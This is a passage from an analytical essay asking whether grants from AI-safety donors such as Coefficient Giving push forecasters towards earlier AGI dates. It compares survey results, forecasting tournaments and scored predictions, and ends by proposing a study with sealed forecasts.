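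Barnett, Erdil and another former colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, went on to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) rejects the case that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. Epoch evidently employed people who doubted both the early dates and the danger. Erdil's new job doesn't easily explain his article either, because a company that sells automation has its own reason to predict AGI soon.

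At Redwood Research, the change in forecast and the funding were even closer in time. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, decided that progress had been slower than he expected. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes full automation of AI research within three years as about half as likely as he had previously thought. Over the year, his median date for that milestone moved from January 2032 to January 2034. Smith reports that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and the commitment of over $70 million came in 2026.

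The money pays for technical research, so Greenblatt's forecasts may have played little part in the funding decision. A median of 2034 also still makes the research look urgent. The case shows that a leading grantee could publish a later date without losing its funding, but a move from 2032 to 2090 would be a much harder test of whether funding depends on early forecasts.

Critics think the funder has treated some people and causes badly, including Holly Elmore's PauseAI US. Yudkowsky has made a similar complaint about MIRI, although MIRI did receive grants. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he thinks the funder's work has done more harm than good overall, partly because Good Ventures limits what it will support. One of the funder's staff has acknowledged that Good Ventures doesn't consider itself the right donor for some right-of-centre advocacy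 on AI policy.

None of these complaints is that someone lost a grant for predicting a late date for AGI. Elmore and Yudkowsky are more alarmed than the funder, and the complaint about right-of-centre groups is about politics. If the funder had refused people for predicting late dates, at least a few would probably have said so by now, since they would risk little by criticising a funder that had already turned them down. But any list of refusals would leave out sceptics who never applied, and they may be the larger group.

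### Which came first

The clearest evidence on the other side is Coefficient Giving's explanation of why its AI budget has grown so fast. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants wrote in 2026 that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The writer's own timelines had also shortened because of rapid progress, AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue, and everyday use of AI. The writer added that people who had taken short timelines seriously were "looking increasingly correct". Claire Zabel, a longtime staff member, now leads a team that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years.

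The same announcement, however, describes most of the work as worth doing "even under long timelines" and says the funder's other AI teams hedge across different timelines. A second reason for giving more was to prepare the field for a possible wave of new donations.

This is an open statement that the funder spends more on AI when it expects AGI sooner, so part of the accusation is true. If everyone at Coefficient Giving came to believe that AGI was fifty years away, some of the money would probably go elsewhere. Karnofsky had written much the same in 2016. Without the 10% forecast, AI would probably still have been one of the funder's areas, but a lower priority.

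The order of events suggests that forecasts influenced funding much more than the reverse. Karnofsky published his estimate before the funder's first large AI grants. Cotra shortened hers in 2022, and spending grew fastest in 2025 and 2026. Alexander Berger's annual letter fits the same pattern. Berger had spent most of his time at the organisation on global health, and he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down. By March 2026 he was struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been than he was. He also noted that expecting recent trends to continue is the kind of thinking that can drive a bubble.

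The order in which the forecasts and the spending came can't settle everything, because both were responding to the same advances in AI. There may also be a feedback loop in which grants let people who expect AGI soon work on forecasting full-time, they persuade the funder, and the funder makes more grants. Even if everyone acted honestly, the funder would become overconfident if it mistook its grantees' agreement for independent evidence.

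Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all left the funder in 2025. Such departures could help to reduce its influence on forecasts, but they are not yet a clear test of what forecasters would conclude without it. Berger wrote that outside research organisations could now provide a good home for such work, and that Coefficient Giving could support it in some cases. Researchers supported in this way may still be influenced by the same donor, even though they have changed employers.

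The incentive is probably stronger now than when most of these forecasts came out. In 2019, the funder's public estimate was a cautious 10% over 20 years, whereas now it publicly praises people with short timelines and has a team devoted to such timelines. Coefficient Giving could measure the effect by asking applicants for forecasts and promising a random half of the applicants that grantmakers won't see their answers.

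### The AI Futures Project changes its mind, twice

Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, relies entirely on donations and grants, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. In its "AI 2027" scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows soon after.

In the discussion of his post about Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said he had shaken his head at the title "AI 2027" because it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for some short-term gains. Members of the AI 2027 team replied that the scenario was never a confident prediction, and that 2027 was roughly the most likely year. The most likely year can come well before the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next two years 15%, and spreads the other 50% over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029.

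By the time the group released a new forecasting model, around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In the scenario, this happens in early 2027. The dates differ partly because the scenario reflects a most likely year rather than a median, but the group's forecasts had also moved later during 2025.

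AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shifted Kokotajlo's median back to an earlier date, mid-2028, and moved his colleague Eli Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. The group's next update, published late, made the dates only slightly earlier.

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 10, 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, a milestone at least as demanding as AGI. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at a leading AI company.

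These revisions count against the crudest form of the accusation, which holds that a group dependent on donations can never push back its AGI forecast. The group published later dates even though this was embarrassing when its best-known work has 2027 in the title. Nor have the predicted dates kept getting later as time passes. At the end of 2025 the group expected the Automated Coder in nearly four years, and a few months later it expected it in little more than two. By November it expected an even harder milestone within about a year.

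The revisions are much weaker evidence against a steady bias. Suppose a forecaster's honest medians over three years are 2034, 2036 and 2031, and the forecaster always subtracts four years to please donors. The published dates would be 2030, 2032 and 2027. They would still move in both directions in response to news, but each would be four years too early. Moving a date from 2027 to 2029 would also lose a forecaster little funding, because donors who worry about AGI in two years will usually worry about it in four.

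The timing of the November update also does not rule out an incentive, since Coefficient Giving praised people with short timelines that same year. But the advances in AI over those months are a simpler explanation, and they would have given forecasters who did not depend on donors the same reason to change their dates.

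## Whether people without safety grants give later dates

Medical researchers have measured how much a study's findings depend on who paid for it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, included 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

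Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, we'd expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones to do so. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the difference in results and low for the difference in conclusions.

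The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did a little better on blinding, which means hiding who is getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the industry bias comes from something these checks miss. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often, so some of the bias may enter when authors write up their findings.

This comparison was possible because most trial reports name their sponsors and trials in the same area of medicine are often similar enough to pool. AGI forecasters, by contrast, seldom list their funders next to a date, and they define AGI in different ways. A trial also ends with a result, whereas nobody can check a forecast of AGI in 2035 until that year. No one seems to have done a similar study of AGI forecasts, so the best substitute is to compare groups with closer and looser ties to safety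 donors.

### What AI researchers expect

Most AI researchers don't work on safety, so their forecasts are a reasonable proxy for those of people without safety grants. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them four times. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to everyone it could contact who had published at six leading venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

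In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mainly asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They reported a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

People closer to the AI safety community gave much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey by AI Digest with 421 respondents, most of whom found it on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. Epoch AI says their views are fairly common within the AI safety community. They used the same definition as Grace's respondents, and half expected such machines by 2030.

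An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), collected experts' estimates before Open Philanthropy had made any AI grants. It asked when AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. A short version was published in 2014.

| Forecasters | When they answered | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's experts | By 2014 | 2040 to 2050 |
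| 738 AI researchers | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| 421 AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | 2030 |

People without safety grants therefore appear to give later dates, by 17 years if we compare the last two rows. But those two surveys were more than a year apart, during which AI progressed rapidly, and the researchers' date had become 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. A survey of both groups in the same month might have found a much smaller gap. The AI Digest respondents chose to follow a newsletter about AI progress, and most of them probably had no grant to protect, so selection could easily explain the rest of the gap.

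The change between 2022 and 2023 counts against the idea that funders drive short timelines. The researchers brought their date forward over what AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months", which included the release of ChatGPT. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, had shortened her timeline in 2022. If grants were the main cause, we wouldn't expect thousands of researchers, most of them outside the safety field, to move in the same direction at around the same time. Some of the change may come from who was surveyed, because AI Impacts invited authors from only two venues in 2022.

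The wording of the question matters more than any of these differences. AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, when all human occupations would become fully automatable. They gave a 50% chance by 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for machines that beat people at every task. The two dates should be close, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reports a very late answer to the question about jobs from the first survey in the series, with a median of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation.

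Grace and colleagues published both the 2047 and 2116 dates, although a surveyor who wanted to alarm people could have published only the first, and one who wanted to reassure them only the second. The method of analysis also leaves room for judgment. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

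*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys like these may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. An AI researcher's career looks more important if AI is about to transform the world, whether or not the researcher has a safety grant.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents. The title of its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that expected dates had become earlier again.

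### Who paid for the surveys

AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and from other EA backers who had supported campaigns about AI's existential risks, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some researchers suspected that this had influenced how the survey framed its questions about extinction. In April 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacked the previous survey, which a presentation called *The AI Dilemma* used to argue that AI was dangerous. In *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business*, she accused the presenters of "freaking people out with dubious survey stats".

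Grace answered the main objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts had given different versions of the questions about extinction to different people, and over 95% of respondents answered at least one, though some critics thought only a handful had. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so worried researchers had little reason to be especially keen to take part. Grace considers a 15% response rate normal for such a large mailing, and another team's bigger survey of AI researchers got only 4%.

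She also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is a good answer to the charge that activists had swamped the survey, but it covers estimates of risk, not dates. Repeating the analysis with AGI dates would show whether people who had barely considered the subject expect AGI later.

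In one of Grace's checks, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected human-level machines earlier. A more representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date, so this bias counts against the accusation.

Her reply about funders is less convincing. She writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little incentive to please anyone. But the money may be easy to find because donors like the results, and researchers can drift towards welcome answers without meaning to. She is more convincing when she points out that AI Impacts spent about $100,000 paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias, which would be odd if it wanted a biased result.

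Her best defence is that the results are poorly suited to manufacturing urgency. A project funded by effective altruists published a date of 2047, seven years later than the median Cotra had given in 2022, along with another date in the next century.

Most of the other evidence also comes from organisations with ties to safety donors. Bostrom and Müller worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Epoch AI wrote its analysis with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and both Epoch and the AI Futures Project rely on donors who care about AI safety. Critics of the field have complained about these surveys but have rarely run their own.

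### Tournaments for experts and generalists

Forecasting tournaments add superforecasters, who have less at stake in AI and unusually good records at predicting events, mostly in politics and world affairs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The experts specialised in AI or in other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics. In its report on the tournament, the institute thanks Open Philanthropy, the Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund for their support, so safety donors helped to pay for this evidence too.

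One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. This is an odd test because it depends on one person's judgment, but it does set a date when someone can check the forecast. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. Again, the people with fewer ties to the field thought AGI was less likely to come early.

The institute now regularly surveys a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. This is the opposite of what the institute's main donor would have hoped for if it wanted evidence for very short timelines.

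The panel also shows how easily a forecast can be misreported. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. It first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. In *Introducing LEAP*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers objected that a guess about other people's opinions isn't a probability, and the institute corrected its report.

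### Executives, a podcaster and an entrepreneur

Some of the shortest timelines now come from people whose income does not depend on safety grants. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. A month later, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028.

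Both men work for a company that profits from the belief that AGI is near, so they are hardly neutral. But in 2011, when DeepMind was a new start-up, Legg already gave even odds of AGI by 2028. His current salary can't explain a forecast he made then and has barely changed since.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the American public. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

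A Nobel-level discovery isn't AGI, but the gap is larger than any in the surveys of researchers. It could exist because people who doubt AI are less likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, because employees hold valuable shares, or because staff see new models before anyone else. None of these explanations involves a charity. If a financial stake does lead people to predict earlier dates, the effect may well be stronger inside AI companies than among grantees.

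The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is further from both the companies and the donors. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. Patel has an incentive too, because a podcast about AI gains listeners when AI seems important. But his podcast was already about AI when he gave later dates, so this incentive can't easily explain why he changed his mind.

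Ege Erdil still gives a later date than most people in this dispute. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. His median for full automation was 2040, though his company, Mechanize, would probably benefit more from a nearer date.

In April 2025, Erdil argued that AGI was decades away. His more recent median of 2040 is about fourteen years away, so he seems to have shortened his timeline too, unless he was describing a different milestone. Erdil and Patel have different interests from safety groups, but both have probably moved in the same direction as the funded forecasters.

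### Who has come closer so far

By late 2026, enough forecasts had come due to check who had been more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the first 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament, and four of them were about AI's performance on tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

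| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than they got, but the experts, who had also thought AGI by 2030 was more likely, came closer. One advance in language models drove all four results, so anyone who had foreseen it would have done well on all of them. The experts' better forecasts therefore shouldn't count as four separate successes.

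The experts' lead may also come partly from a general optimism about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts were again further off. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

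Epoch AI's analysis comes closest to testing short timelines against long ones. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had predicted how AI would do in 2025 on five tests related to AI research. Epoch compared the accuracy of those who expected human-level machines by 2030 with that of those who expected them later. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, with an average score of 0.059 against −0.014, but individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

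The respondents as a whole were fairly accurate. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. They overestimated AI's score on a programming test and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

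By 2026, AI was advancing faster than most forecasts had predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions by several groups, including his own. He had told the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI had passed that level by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

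The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 made the largest error. Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, and OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did better, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040.

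Forecasts that were too early are also easy to find. Todd reports, citing the scenario's own authors, that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in "AI 2027". At that speed, something the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would arrive between about July 2027 and February 2028. That delay of roughly three to ten months is small compared with the researchers' error of 28 years. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, however, giving the largest AI company an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

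Todd's own 2025 article about AGI appeared on the website of 80,000 Hours, the EA careers organisation, so he isn't a disinterested judge. But he admits to errors in both directions, and thinks his revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may be too high.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much less flattering picture. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, all of them too early:

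- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site lists only five predictions, and it picks the loudest, which are more likely than most to be exaggerated. None of the four men depended on safety grants, and three run AI companies, so the list gives more reason to suspect executives than charities. Todd also finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

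### What the scores say about "exaggerated"

If grants had led people to claim faster progress than the evidence supports, we would expect those closest to the safety community to have repeatedly overestimated AI's progress on questions that have since been resolved. In the scored forecasts, they overestimated AI's results on some tests, underestimated them on others, and badly underestimated its revenue. People who expected AGI later did no better on the 2025 questions, and several large groups of them were much worse at forecasting AI's progress in mathematics.

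This is good evidence against habitual exaggeration, but it can't confirm a date for AGI. Someone can predict AI test scores correctly and still be wrong about how far away AGI is. According to Epoch AI, Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", disagree more about how much the scores reveal about progress towards AGI than about how fast they will rise, so even perfect predictions of the scores couldn't settle the larger disagreement.

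Forecasters with long timelines can also point to the wider economy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there haven't been any. Patel wrote that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch thought the 2025 results largely supported this, apart from the revenue figures.

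The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. That result concerns risks rather than when AGI will arrive, but it is a reason not to trust someone's forecast for 2035 merely because they did well in 2025.

### A study that could settle more

The surveys and tournaments compare different people, so they can't separate the effect of a grant from the differences that led to it. A better study would follow the same people over time. Researchers with no funding from AI companies or safety donors would ask people applying for safety grants how likely AGI is by the end of 2032, then ask again one and two years later. They would put the same questions to AI researchers who had never applied. Everyone would get the same written definition of AGI, and an independent panel would decide whether it had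 been met.

Suppose that applicants who later won grants started at 50% and rose to 60%. The researchers would match them with unsuccessful applicants who had similar careers and also started at 50%, but who rose only to 55%. Researchers who had never applied started at 25%. The three groups would then give separate estimates of three things:

- Selection: applicants began 25 percentage points above researchers who had never applied.
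- News about AI: the unsuccessful applicants rose by 5 points without a grant.
- The grant: winners rose by a further 5 points.

If individual changes typically varied by about 20 points, the study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that last difference. Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, so two years of its grants, or one year of several funders' grants, would probably be enough.

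A further rise among the winners wouldn't prove that they were misrepresenting their views. A grant pays for time to study AI, and they may have changed their minds because of what they learned. To test for misrepresentation, the researchers would publish a random half of the forecasts under the forecasters' names and keep the other half sealed. They would also include questions about test scores, revenue and jobs whose answers would be known within two years.

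| Comparison | Result that would support the accusation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Winners and similar unsuccessful applicants | Winners move towards earlier dates, and move back when their grants end | Both groups move together |
| Named and sealed forecasts | Grantees give earlier dates under their own names | No difference |
| Questions that come due within two years | Winners increasingly overestimate progress | Winners become more accurate, or their errors go in both directions |

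If grant winners moved towards earlier dates even in sealed forecasts, and became less accurate, the most likely explanation would be that they had sincerely deceived themselves. If they became more accurate, the grants would be improving their forecasts, and critics would need another reason to object to the funding.

AI systems could provide another comparison on the short-term questions. They have probably matched superforecasters on one standard test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI systems don't apply for grants, though the companies that train them have a stake in the answers.

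The hardest problem is getting honest initial forecasts, because people who hope for a grant may already have adjusted theirs before they apply. Winners and losers would then begin with the same bias, and comparing them would not reveal it. The sealed forecasts would help only if applicants trusted that no funder would ever see them. It would be safer to ask students for forecasts before they choose a field and then wait to see who applies.
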